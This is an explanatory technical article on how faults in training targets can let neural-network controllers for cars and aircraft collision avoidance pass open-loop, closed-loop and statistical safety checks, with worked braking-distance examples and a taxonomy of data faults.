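# Verifying neural-network controllers against faults in their training data

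## What a neural controller learns from and what a safety check shows

A neural controller is a neural network that takes the measured state of a physical system and returns a command for it. Researchers have built such controllers to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, to fly a quadrotor along a path and to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network's behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs, over a large set of example states, are close to the outputs that the training data gives as correct. The outputs given in the data are the training targets, and the person or program that produced them is the target source.

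A target fault is a training target that differs from what the system ought to do in that state. Such faults complicate verification, which aims to establish by proof or testing that the controller is safe. A network that accurately reproduces a wrong target scores well on every measure that compares the network with its training data. Whether a safety check can expose the fault depends on what the check compares.

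### The control loop

Control engineers call both the physical system and its mathematical model the plant. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the plant's state s(t) changes continuously according to the differential equation s′(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t)), where u(t) is the command in force. Every T seconds, a sampler reads the state and passes it to the controller, which has one period to compute a command. The plant then receives that command, held constant, throughout the next period. With T = 1 second, a command computed from the state at second 3 acts on the plant from second 4 to second 5.

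Each command from a neural controller changes the state from which it computes later commands. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls such systems neural feedback loops. A slightly wrong command may do no harm if the next one corrects it, but the same small error repeated for a minute may carry the plant into states that the training data never covered.

### Where the training targets come from

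The most direct source of training targets is a person. An engineer records what a driver or pilot did in each state and trains the network to do the same, including the late reactions and bad habits. The targets can also come from an existing automatic controller. It behaves more consistently than a person, but any mistake in its design will appear in the targets wherever the conditions that trigger it occur.

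Model predictive control (MPC) is a common automatic control method that chooses commands by repeated optimisation. At each step, the optimiser starts from the current state x₀ and considers sequences of N future commands. For each sequence, it predicts the states that would follow, using a plant model xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, uₙ), and adds up a cost ℓ(xₙ, uₙ) for every step plus a cost for the final state. Among the sequences that keep all states and commands within their permitted limits, it picks the one with the lowest total cost. The controller then applies only the first command, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

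This computation has to finish within one control period, often on modest hardware, which is the usual reason for training a network to imitate the optimiser. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes one such network that ran 2,800 times faster than the exact controller. Its average constraint violation was low, but ten times as large as the exact controller's. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) applied the same approach to steering and included experiments on a physical vehicle.

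Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's error in copying the optimiser as a disturbance. Suppose the network's command never differs from the optimiser's by more than ε, and a unit change in command moves the next state by at most L. The error then displaces the next state by at most L·ε. If the plant can also multiply an existing displacement by up to M per step, the total after n steps is at most L·ε·(Mⁿ − 1)/(M − 1). With illustrative values of ε = 0.1, L = 0.5 and M = 1.1, the bound is 0.05 after one step and about 0.80 after ten. The optimiser works with limits tightened by these amounts so that the network still respects the real ones. But ε only measures distance from the optimiser's command, so the guarantee can hold while the network reproduces errors in the optimiser's cost,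 limits or plant model.

Lookup tables are a third source of training targets. A designer divides the state space into a grid, computes the best command for every grid point, and stores the results. Such a table can take up gigabytes, and a network trained on its entries is a much smaller, approximate substitute.

Reinforcement learning needs no targets. The network tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and training strengthens those that earn a high score from a reward function. The reward can be wrong in the same way as a target. In the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise, a car must climb the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to climb it directly, so it has to back up the left-hand slope first to gain speed. Rewarding the car at every instant for being further to the right would penalise it for backing up.

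### Four things that can disagree

Whether a neural controller is "correct" depends on the intended behaviour, the training targets, the trained network and the plant, and any two of these can fail to match. One example is the adaptive cruise controller from the benchmark collection in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019). A network trained from model predictive control (MPC) sets the acceleration of a car that follows another. The intended behaviour is to hold a set speed of 30 m/s while staying at least 10 + 1.4v metres behind the lead car, where v is the following car's speed in m/s and 1.4 seconds is the time gap. At the set speed, the safe distance is 52 metres.

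Suppose an engineer sets the optimiser's time gap to 0.4 instead of 1.4. The optimiser then treats 22 metres as a safe distance, and for a car 40 metres behind the leader it computes a command that lets the car stay there when it should drop back. The targets no longer reflect the intended behaviour, but the network may still match them almost perfectly.

Even with the right time gap, the network's outputs can differ from sound targets, for instance in a region where examples were sparse. The real car can also differ from the modelled one, because the benchmark's equations include a small friction term but nothing for a slope or a wet road. Everett remarks that the models used for control design usually differ in this way from the systems that engineers deploy.

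Of the four, the intended behaviour is the hardest to obtain, because it is rarely written down in full. For ordinary aircraft software, engineers refine the system's requirements into a complete specification of each component and check the component against it. Clavière and colleagues point out that a neural network's specification is generally the example data, which defines the behaviour only at isolated points. The network then both learns from the data and is judged against it.

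### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering has standard terms for how a mistake in one place leads to an accident in another. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. A fault stays dormant until some input activates it. A component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system.

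In the cruise-control example, the chain starts with the mistyped 0.4, a fault in the optimiser. The fault becomes active when the optimiser computes a command for a car 40 metres behind its leader, and the wrong command enters the data as a target fault. Training carries this fault into the network's weights, where it stays dormant while the car is well behind its leader. When traffic brings the car to 40 metres, the network issues the wrong command, which is an error in the running system. If the car then gets closer than the required distance, the system has failed. Some errors cause no failure, for example because the lead car pulls away first.

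Avižienis and colleagues also say that a service can fail either by violating its specification or by satisfying a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. Target faults fall into the second category whenever the training data serves as the specification.

### Kinds of check

An open-loop check tests the network's output for given inputs, without the plant. A typical property is that a collision-avoidance network advises a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A closed-loop check tests the controller and plant together over time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give a closed-loop property for the cruise controller. When the lead car suddenly brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2, the gap must stay at or above the safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The lead car starts between positions 90 and 110 at a speed of 32 to 32.2, and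 the following car starts between 10 and 11 at a speed of 30 to 30.2.

Either kind of property can be checked formally or statistically. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the property holds for every state in a stated set. For a single network, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searches for an input that violates the property. Each unit in the network outputs max(0, z) for input z, so it has two modes, off or passing its input through unchanged. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is a linear function that standard methods can handle. Because 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, the solver rules out many at once where it can. If it finds an input that violates the property, that input is a counterexample. If it rules out every combination, the property holds. If it runs out of time, the question stays open.

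Closed-loop proofs are harder. The usual method, reachability analysis, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could enter and checks that this set contains no unsafe state. The computed set is normally somewhat too large, and because each step starts from the previous step's set, the excess accumulates. The proof can therefore fail even when the system is safe.

A statistical check estimates, from sampled states or runs, how often a property holds. Its confidence level comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a fraction p̂ of n independent samples fails, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds p̂ by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). For a margin of t = 0.01 and 99% confidence, n must be at least 23,026. If 0.5% of that many samples fail, we can claim with 99% confidence that the true rate is below 1.5%. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*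 (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) applies the inequality to check whether a network's command stays within the deviation that a robust MPC design can tolerate. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) checks a closed-loop property by estimating the probability of a near mid-air collision from 1.5 million simulated aircraft encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise.

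Passing a formal closed-loop check shows that, for every initial state in the set X₀, the run that plant model f produces under this controller satisfies property P. Passing a statistical check shows, at a stated confidence, that at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs drawn from distribution D satisfy P. An open-loop check uses no plant model, so it doesn't show where the plant ends up. Even a full proof of the cruise-control property would not show what happens if the lead car brakes at −4, or in the sixth second. It would also guarantee safety only if the safe distance written into the property is adequate.

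### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on verifying neural controllers uses one example, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu). It is the variant for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. Once a second, it issues one of five horizontal advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship, in response to another aircraft, the intruder. The advisories are clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right at 3 degrees per second. They depend on seven inputs. The networks' input ranges, listed below, come from *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022).

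| Input | Meaning | Range or values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until vertical separation is lost | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 or 100 s |
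| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five |

The designers computed the advisories by dynamic programming. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory leads from the current state to possible next states with given probabilities. The score Q(s, a) of advisory a in state s is the immediate reward R(s, a) plus the average, weighted by those probabilities, of the best score available in the next state. Repeating this calculation over a grid of states fills a table. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and takes the advisory with the best score. The result is optimal for the chosen rewards and probabilities, which are human judgements. Julian and colleagues mention one revision of the scores, made because the table too often switched from a turn advisory to clear-of-conflict too early.

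Their table had 120 million grid points with five scores each and took up more than 2 gigabytes even after the designers had thinned it by a factor of 180, which was too much for certified avionics. A first network compressed the table well but took 50 times as long to evaluate. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the data by the nine values of τ and the five previous advisories and trained 45 small networks, only one of which runs at each step. Each network takes the five remaining inputs and returns five scores. Because the advisory depends on which score is best, a tiny error can change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal. Training therefore adds an extra penalty for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others.

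Katz and colleagues used 45 networks, which they describe as an "early prototype". Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units. That gives about 13,300 parameters per network and 600,000 in total, or one for every thousand numbers in the table. (Julian and colleagues describe a version with 45 units per layer, and in their convention the highest score is best, whereas for Katz and colleagues it is the lowest.) Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, call these networks the most widely used reference implementation in the literature. The tables have since changed. Boniol and colleagues describe five of them, one per previous advisory, with nearly 90 million states each and ten values of τ, so anyone comparing networks with tables has to specify which tables they mean.

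For a closed-loop check, Bak and Tran count a state as unsafe when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and τ is zero. The safety property is that no encounter beginning beyond 60,760 feet reaches such a state. Their plant model assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and that the ownship also keeps its speed, follows every advisory immediately and has perfect sensors. They concede that several of these assumptions are strong, but argue that a collision-avoidance system should at least be safe under them.

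## How a controller trained on wrong targets passes its checks

A safety check can miss a fault in the training targets in three ways. It can compare the network with the same faulty targets, so a network that accurately reproduces the fault passes. It can rely on a safety property or a plant model that contains the same mistake as the targets. Or it can use a sound property and a sound model but never reach the states where the fault has an effect. A car that must brake before an obstacle illustrates all three with simple numbers.

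### A car that brakes too late

A car drives at constant speed towards a stationary obstacle. Its neural controller takes the speed v and the distance d to the obstacle, and returns either "hold" or "brake". The first "brake" command applies the brakes fully, and they stay on until the car stops. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the controller and the brakes react instantly.

A car with constant deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The engineer generates the training targets with a program that labels a state "brake" if d ≤ v²/(2 × 8) + 5 and "hold" otherwise. The engineer expects the car to decelerate at 8 m/s² and adds a safety margin of 5 metres. But the engineer copied the 8 from the data sheet of a different car model, and this car can decelerate at only 5 m/s².

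At 20 m/s, a car following the targets starts braking 400/16 + 5 = 30 metres from the obstacle, but it needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. After 30 metres of braking, its squared speed is 20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The 5-metre margin gives some protection, since at this speed the car would still stop in time with a deceleration of about 6.7 m/s² or more. Below about 11.5 m/s, the margin hides the fault completely, because v²/16 + 5 is larger than v²/10.

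| Speed | Braking begins at | Distance needed at 5 m/s² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 10 m | stops 1.3 m before the obstacle |
| 15 m/s | 19.1 m | 22.5 m | hits it at 5.9 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 40 m | hits it at 10 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 61.3 m | 90 m | hits it at 17 m/s |

### Checking the network against the same targets

Developers usually set aside part of the data before training, then measure how often the network disagrees with it. Suppose the held-out states evenly cover speeds from 0 to 30 m/s and distances from 0 to 100 metres, and the network switches from "hold" to "brake" within 0.1 metres of where the targets do. The network then disagrees with the held-out targets in at most 0.1% of states.

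With the right deceleration and the same margin, the switch would come at v²/10 + 5 metres. That is 0.0375v² metres earlier than in the targets, or 11.25 metres on average over this range of speeds. About 11% of the targets are therefore wrong, even though the held-out error is close to zero. A larger held-out set would not change this, because the same program would generate its targets using the same deceleration of 8 m/s².

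Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, deliberately added labelling errors to a set of training images. When they put the same errors into the validation set, the models still appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong. They describe the experiment only briefly, and one of them works for a data-labelling company, so the 25% is best read as an illustration rather than a threshold.

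Control data can go wrong in this way by accident. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compared programs that label states as safe or unsafe. The labels are used to train a control barrier function, which marks out a region of safe states that a controller must not leave. On an inverted pendulum, one program treated states at the edge of the data as unsafe and misclassified safe states near the origin as edge states. Another generated "unsafe" examples by applying actions to the states that an expert had visited. Where those states lay close together, the "unsafe" examples landed among safe ones. Both errors were visible because the pendulum had a predefined safe set to plot the labels against. Held-out labels from the same programs would have contained the same errors.

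Better measures of imitation also fail to detect wrong targets. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* scores a steering command by its consequences instead of its distance from the expert's command. The method fixes the network's command as the first step, optimises the remaining steps, and measures the extra cost. This is an improvement because two steering errors of equal size can have very different effects near a sharp bend. But the extra cost is zero exactly when the network's command equals the expert's, and the optimiser calculates it with its own plant model. For the braking car, a score of this kind computed with a deceleration of 8 would be zero for braking at 30 metres.

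### Proofs that share the mistake

A closed-loop proof doesn't use the targets, but it can still miss an error in them if the plant model contains the same error. While the braking car slows, d falls at rate v and v falls at rate a, so d − v²/(2a) stays constant. It equals the distance left when the car stops. If a = 8 and the network starts braking at a distance within 0.1 metres of v²/16 + 5, at least 4.9 metres are left at every speed, and the controller passes. The mathematics is correct, but the plant model's deceleration is wrong because the engineer took it from the same data sheet as the targets.

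Suppose the plant model now allows any deceleration a from 5 to 8 m/s². The distance left is v²/16 + 5 − v²/(2a), which is smallest at a = 5. At 20 m/s it is 25 + 5 − 40 = −10 metres, so the car reaches the obstacle before it stops, and v = 20, d = 30 and a = 5 form a counterexample. The verifier can find it without being given the true deceleration, but only if the range extends low enough. With a range of 7 to 9 m/s², the proof would pass for all speeds up to 20 m/s.

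*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) reports a very similar fault in a published case study on highway driving. The written specification guarantees only a minimum braking force for the controlled car, while the car in front may brake at maximum force. The paper's safety condition therefore assumes that the controlled car brakes at the minimum force and the front car at the maximum, and requires at least a car's length between their stopping points. In the case study's simulator, however, the controlled car could always brake at maximum force, and a network trained there by reinforcement learning learned to rely on this.

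When Prebet and colleagues verified this network against the specification, they found 14,917 regions of counterexample states. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. In a separate test where the front car braked hard and the controlled car had weak brakes, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Brake force was only part of the reason. Prebet and colleagues point out that front cars in the training simulator rarely braked hard, and that training runs probably started from a small part of the permitted states. The network learned from rewards rather than training targets, so the fault was in the simulator. A proof that used the simulator's brake force would have contained the same wrong assumption.

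"Brake" also meant different things in the simulator and the specification. In the simulator's supplied configuration, the command lowered a reference speed by 5 m/s, and a second controller then adjusted the car's speed to match. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a reference speed of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with a direct braking command before they could apply their proof rules.

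A shared model can also be wrong about the sensors. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues trained a dozen networks to steer a small racing car through right-angled hallways using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. They used the same models of the car and the LiDAR for training and the closed-loop proof. The property to be proved was that a car starting within a 20-centimetre-wide strip would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. In the LiDAR model, every ray returned the distance to the wall it hit. In the real hallway, some rays bounced off reflective surfaces, which made the surroundings appear to have gaps (*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

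On the physical car, the verified controllers drove safely about 90% of the time when Ivanov and colleagues covered the reflective surfaces, and crashed more often when they didn't. The researchers reproduced the unsafe behaviour in simulation by adding the faulty ray patterns they had observed. The proof method could reveal the problem only after someone knew to include those patterns in the model, and even then the researchers could not train a network that handled them.

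Some methods transfer a safety guarantee from the expert to the network. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) shows that a learned controller can keep a system inside its safe set, despite errors that build up over time, if the expert does so with enough tolerance for disturbances. But if the expert's safe set is calculated for a deceleration of 8 m/s², the guarantee applies only to a car that can brake that hard.

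### States that the check does not reach

Suppose the team also tests the real car with its real brakes, so the result doesn't rely on the targets or the plant model being correct. The test track is short, and the car never exceeds 11 m/s. At that speed the network starts braking 12.6 metres from the obstacle and the car needs 12.1 metres to stop, so it stops about half a metre before the obstacle in every run. A proof that used the correct deceleration of 5 m/s² would also succeed if its starting states included only speeds up to 11 m/s. Both results are correct, but they don't cover the higher speeds at which the car crashes.

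Random sampling can miss a region even when it lies inside the permitted set, and detecting a fault that rarely acts may require very large samples. The section on statistical testing gives the calculation. Prebet and colleagues' second network is a clear example of this problem. They improved its training by starting 80% of the runs from states in which the car could still avoid a crash, and by giving other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking deceleration at 5 m/s².

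This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but the verifier returned 11,059 regions of counterexample states. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car. In a few cases (181 and 40, respectively), the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which Prebet and colleagues traced to the simulator's coarse time steps, but most of the crashes were genuine. The experiment doesn't show that wrong training signals caused them, but a fault confined to those regions would have passed the same 1,000 runs.

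### Other causes of the same crash

A crash at 10 m/s does not show that the training targets were wrong. The network may have copied correct targets badly, it may have taken the car into states that the training data did not cover, or the car may have changed since training. In every case in the table, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 30 metres, and the impact speed is the same.

| Cause | Braking distance in the targets | Braking distance learned by the network | Deceleration at training | Deceleration at the crash |
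|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fault | 30 m | 30 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Imperfect approximation | 45 m | 30 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Drift | 45 m | 45 m in familiar states, 30 m in unfamiliar ones | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Changed plant | 30 m | 30 m | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

Imperfect approximation is the cause that ordinary held-out tests can detect. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to limited data, noise in the learning process and poor modelling of cause and effect. The paper classifies the resulting errors by where the loss, the measured difference between the network's output and the target, exceeds a chosen threshold. A transient error affects a single point but not its neighbours, a conditional error raises the average loss over one region, and a systematic error affects every point. All three definitions treat the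 recorded target as correct, so a network that perfectly copies the braking car's targets has no error under them, even though the car crashes.

Drift occurs when small errors in imitation add up and carry the plant into unfamiliar states, where the network's errors grow. *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) counters this with the established algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer runs the trained network, collects the states it reaches, gets the expert's command for each, adds these to the data and retrains. This helps if the expert is right, but if the expert is the program that assumes 8 m/s², every round adds more faulty targets. A car that drifts into a state with 35 metres left at 20 m/s will get the target "hold", although it needs 40 metres to stop.

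A changed plant can look exactly like a target fault in operation. If the car really did brake at 8 m/s² when the engineer prepared the data and its brakes later wore down to 5, then the targets, the network and the crash are the same as in the original example. The difference lies in the history. A brake test on the day of training would have confirmed the 8 for the car that wore out, and refuted it for the car with the wrong data sheet. Repeated brake tests during operation address wear, but a target fault is present from the first day. (How to attribute a particular counterexample to its cause belongs with the section on closed-loop proofs.)

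### When lower training error makes the controller worse

The network's error relative to the intended behaviour is (network − target) + (target − intended). Training reduces only the first term. If the targets are correct, this brings the network closer to the intended behaviour. If they are wrong, the second term remains in full, and training may remove a fitting error that had been cancelling some of it.

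Suppose that training adjusts a single number θ, the distance at which the network starts braking at 20 m/s, and that each training step removes a tenth of the gap between θ and the target. The correct value is 45 metres, but the faulty target is 30. If θ starts at 60, it reaches 44.3 after 7 steps, close to the correct value. After 10 steps it is 40.5, and the car still stops just in time. After 11 it is 39.4 and the car hits the obstacle, and after 50 it is about 30.2. The training error falls at every step, including the 11th, which makes the controller unsafe.

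A more capable network can make this worse by fitting the faults more closely. Cook and Klawa write that, in a study of errors in widely used test sets by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), high-capacity models often appeared more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to reproduce systematic labelling flaws.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, studied how training can succeed but produce wrong results in several kinds of system. Their mathematical model adds a persistent bias b to each training step, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇L(θₜ) + b), where L is the loss for the true objective, ∇L is its slope and η is the step size. They prove that if L is shaped like a smooth bowl with one lowest point and η is small enough, training converges to the point where ∇L = −b. Unless b is zero, this is not the lowest point, where ∇L = 0. For the braking distance, L = ½(θ − 45)²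 and b = 15, so training settles at 30 instead of 45. The proof shows only that this can happen, since real networks have far more irregular losses.

In the experiments, the researchers trained a model on clean data, then introduced a known bias, and compared the training signal with the true results throughout. In the clearest case, they fine-tuned a language model on school mathematics problems. After the clean stage, it correctly answered 67% of the test questions on percentages, ratios and fractions. They then multiplied the final answers to training questions of this type by 1.25 and left the other questions unchanged. Over 8,000 further steps, the training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007, while accuracy against the original answers fell from 67% to 6%. Accuracy on the other questions fell only from 77% to about 70%, so the model had not simply broken down.

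In a smaller demonstration, Zhang and colleagues selected 433 chest X-rays so that, in the training and validation data, every image of an enlarged heart came from one X-ray view and every normal image came from the other. The model scored 97.9% on the validation set but only 39.6% on test images that reversed the pairing. The validation data had the same bias as the training data, so it did not reveal the problem. The disease labels were all correct, so this was not strictly a target fault.

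Not every bias had such an effect. When the researchers randomly changed the labels of about half of the automobile images in a standard image collection, average accuracy on real automobiles ended between 92% and 94%. When they instead chose the changes based on the network's current predictions, to create or reinforce its mistakes, average accuracy ended between 23% and 50%, with large differences between runs.

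Besides the language model and the image classifiers, which are not controllers, the study trained controllers for simulated walking robots, but these learned from rewards rather than target commands. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowered one robot's true performance by 30% to 42%, while training continued without visible trouble. Randomly reversing the sign of the learning signal had no clear effect at a rate of 30%, but at a rate of 70% with the longest exposure, it lowered both robots' performance by more than 85%. None of the experiments involved formal verification. They support the general point that a falling loss is not evidence of correct targets, but they can't show how often the checks on a neural controller would miss a fault.

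Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could correct an established error. They say this requires external ground truth, obtained independently of the learning process, and a specific judgement to test against it. For the braking car, that would mean measuring the deceleration and choosing to compare it with the 8. In one experiment, a simulated search for the best solution had settled on the wrong region in 19 runs. Ten additional true observations at random places corrected none of these runs, while five from the overlooked region corrected all 19. The researchers had selected these runs because they contained the error, and they already knew which region the search had overlooked.

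## Writing down a fault model for the training targets

The braking car's targets were wrong because its engineer copied one number from the wrong data sheet. Someone verifying a controller doesn't know whether the data contains that fault, another one or none. To judge whether a check would reveal a fault, they first have to write a fault model, which states which faults are possible.

### Notation

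Let s₁, …, s_N be the states in the training data, and let u\*(s) be the correct command for state s, the one the intended behaviour requires. The correct dataset is D\* = {(sᵢ, u\*(sᵢ))}. The network trains on the recorded dataset D = {(sᵢ, uᵢ)}, where uᵢ is the command recorded for sᵢ. A fault is a map F that turns the correct dataset into the recorded one, so D = F(D\*). Example i has a target fault if uᵢ ≠ u\*(sᵢ). Since nobody has D\* in practice, a fault model describes a set of possible maps F, sometimes with a probability for each.

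Some states have more than one correct command. A car heading straight for an obstacle may be able to pass it on either side. In such a state, u\*(s) becomes a set of acceptable commands, and a target is faulty if it lies outside the set.

A fault model specifies the kind of change, the states affected, the size and the frequency. For the braking car, the fault changes "brake" to "hold". The affected states are those with v²/16 + 5 < d ≤ v²/10 + 5, where v is the speed and d the distance to the obstacle. The size is the delay in braking, 0.0375v² metres. For frequency, the fault changes every example in that band, about 11% of the data.

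Describing faults with several causes takes a little more notation. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) uses a dependency graph to show which clean values and random variables determine each recorded value. It also pairs each corruption function with a pattern that selects the records to change. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) uses Markov kernels, functions that assign each input a probability distribution over outputs. If the controller has only two commands, a kernel is a 2 × 2 table of probabilities, and multiplying two tables gives the combined effect of two successive faults. Suppose a labelling program mislabels 5% of cases and a file conversion then swaps 10% of the labels at random. The share of wrong targets is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, rather than 15%, because some swaps correct an earlier mistake.

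### Kinds of fault

| Kind | Recorded target for state sᵢ |
|---|---|
| Random wrong target | u\*(sᵢ) + eᵢ with probability η, where the errors eᵢ are independent |
| Constant offset | u\*(sᵢ) + β |
| Wrong scale | α·u\*(sᵢ) |
| Sign reversal | −u\*(sᵢ) |
| Time misalignment | u\*(sᵢ₋ₖ), the command from k steps earlier |
| Saturated output | u\*(sᵢ), cut off at a limit that should not apply |
| Failed optimiser output | the last command tried before the optimiser gave up |
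| Wrong plant parameter | the command that would be correct for a different plant |
| Region-limited fault | any of the above if sᵢ is in region R, otherwise u\*(sᵢ) |
| Missing or duplicated example | u\*(sᵢ), but the example appears zero times or several times |

Random wrong targets are the easiest to simulate. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) selects a fixed share of the examples at random and adds λ·std(a) to each selected command, where std(a) is the standard deviation of all commands in the data and λ is a random number between −ε and ε. With ε = 1, the selected commands are wrong by half a standard deviation on average. People's mistakes have more structure. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) imitates a human operating a robot remotely by adding noise that is not independent from step to step and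 fades as the task nears completion.

A simple speed controller shows what a constant offset, a wrong scale or a reversed sign does. Let e be the car's speed minus the set speed. Once a second, the controller should set the acceleration to −0.5e, which halves the error by the next update. If every target is 0.2 m/s² too high, the car settles 0.4 m/s above the set speed, where the offset cancels the correction.

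Scale faults often come from mismatched units. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) lists scaling errors, inconsistent units and swapped values among the common problems in tabular data. If the targets are in feet per second squared and the car applies them as metres per second squared, each correction is 3.28 times too strong. Each second, the speed error changes sign and shrinks to only 64% of its previous size. A factor above 4 would make the error grow. A reversed sign at the correct scale makes it grow by half every second.

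Time misalignment usually arises when two recording devices have different clocks or delays. In a recording of the correct speed controller, the error two seconds earlier is four times the current error. If the recorded commands lag by two seconds, the target for error e is −0.5 × 4e = −2e. A network that learns this rule turns an error of 1 m/s into −1 m/s and back again, so the car never settles. The recorded pairs lie on a straight line, so the network can fit them exactly. While the car holds a constant speed, successive commands are equal and the misalignment has no effect.

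Recording equipment can saturate an output. If a logger cannot store accelerations below −3 m/s², it records a driver's emergency stop at −8 m/s² as moderate braking, but records all gentler manoeuvres correctly. A failed optimiser output gets into the data when an optimiser reaches its time limit and returns its latest attempt with a status code, and a script saves the attempted command but discards the code. These failures are probably unevenly spread across states, because the optimisation problem is harder to solve in some states than in others.

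*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with an optimiser that swings up a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The optimiser needed a good initial guess and could find different solutions for nearby states. A network trained to minimise squared error averages the conflicting commands and follows neither. If a car can pass an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left or right, the average steers it straight at the obstacle. Both targets are correct, so checking them one by one would find no fault. De Baecke and colleagues gave less weight to examples whose solutions took longer than those of their neighbours. Fewer runs failed with this weighting, but it can't resolve a conflict between two equally fast solutions.

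A wrong plant parameter changes the targets consistently, as with the braking car's deceleration of 8 m/s². Correcting the parameter afterwards doesn't fix the network. De Baecke and colleagues note that changing the expert's parameters normally means regenerating the data and retraining from scratch.

Missing and duplicated examples belong in a fault model because they change how much influence the other faults have. They are not strictly target faults, since every remaining target may be correct. Suppose ten examples lie close to one state, and one of them has a wrong target. If a script stores that example ten times, its ten copies outnumber the nine correct examples. Optimiser data has such imbalances even without mistakes, because it tends to contain many examples from regions where the best command hardly changes. De Baecke and colleagues removed redundant examples and kept 708,312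 of 1,189,320.

Software can turn a fault model of this kind into faulty data. *Software Framework for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems*, by Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues, describes one such program, dpEmu. The user describes the structure of the data as a tree and attaches filters to its leaves. Each filter applies one kind of fault with adjustable parameters. One example adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to images of handwritten digits, then deletes each pixel with probability 0.3. The ready-made filters include one for sensor drift, and users can write their own, for instance to shift commands in time.

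The program's standard routine adds faults to the test data and lets the user train on either clean or faulty data. A study of target faults must keep the correct targets in the test data, or the measured accuracy will be misleading. Nurminen and colleagues also found it hard to say which fault harmed image recognition most, because blur, rain and low resolution have no common scale. For a controller, we can express the size of every fault as an effect on the plant, such as metres of braking distance.

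### Why location can matter more than number

Training fits one rule to many nearby examples, so independent errors partly cancel. If n nearby targets have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√n. With σ = 1 m/s² and 100 examples, the average is typically wrong by 0.1 m/s². If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.2, it is 0.46 m/s² for 100 examples and still 0.45 m/s² for 10,000. A constant offset is the extreme case, where ρ = 1 and the errors don't cancel.

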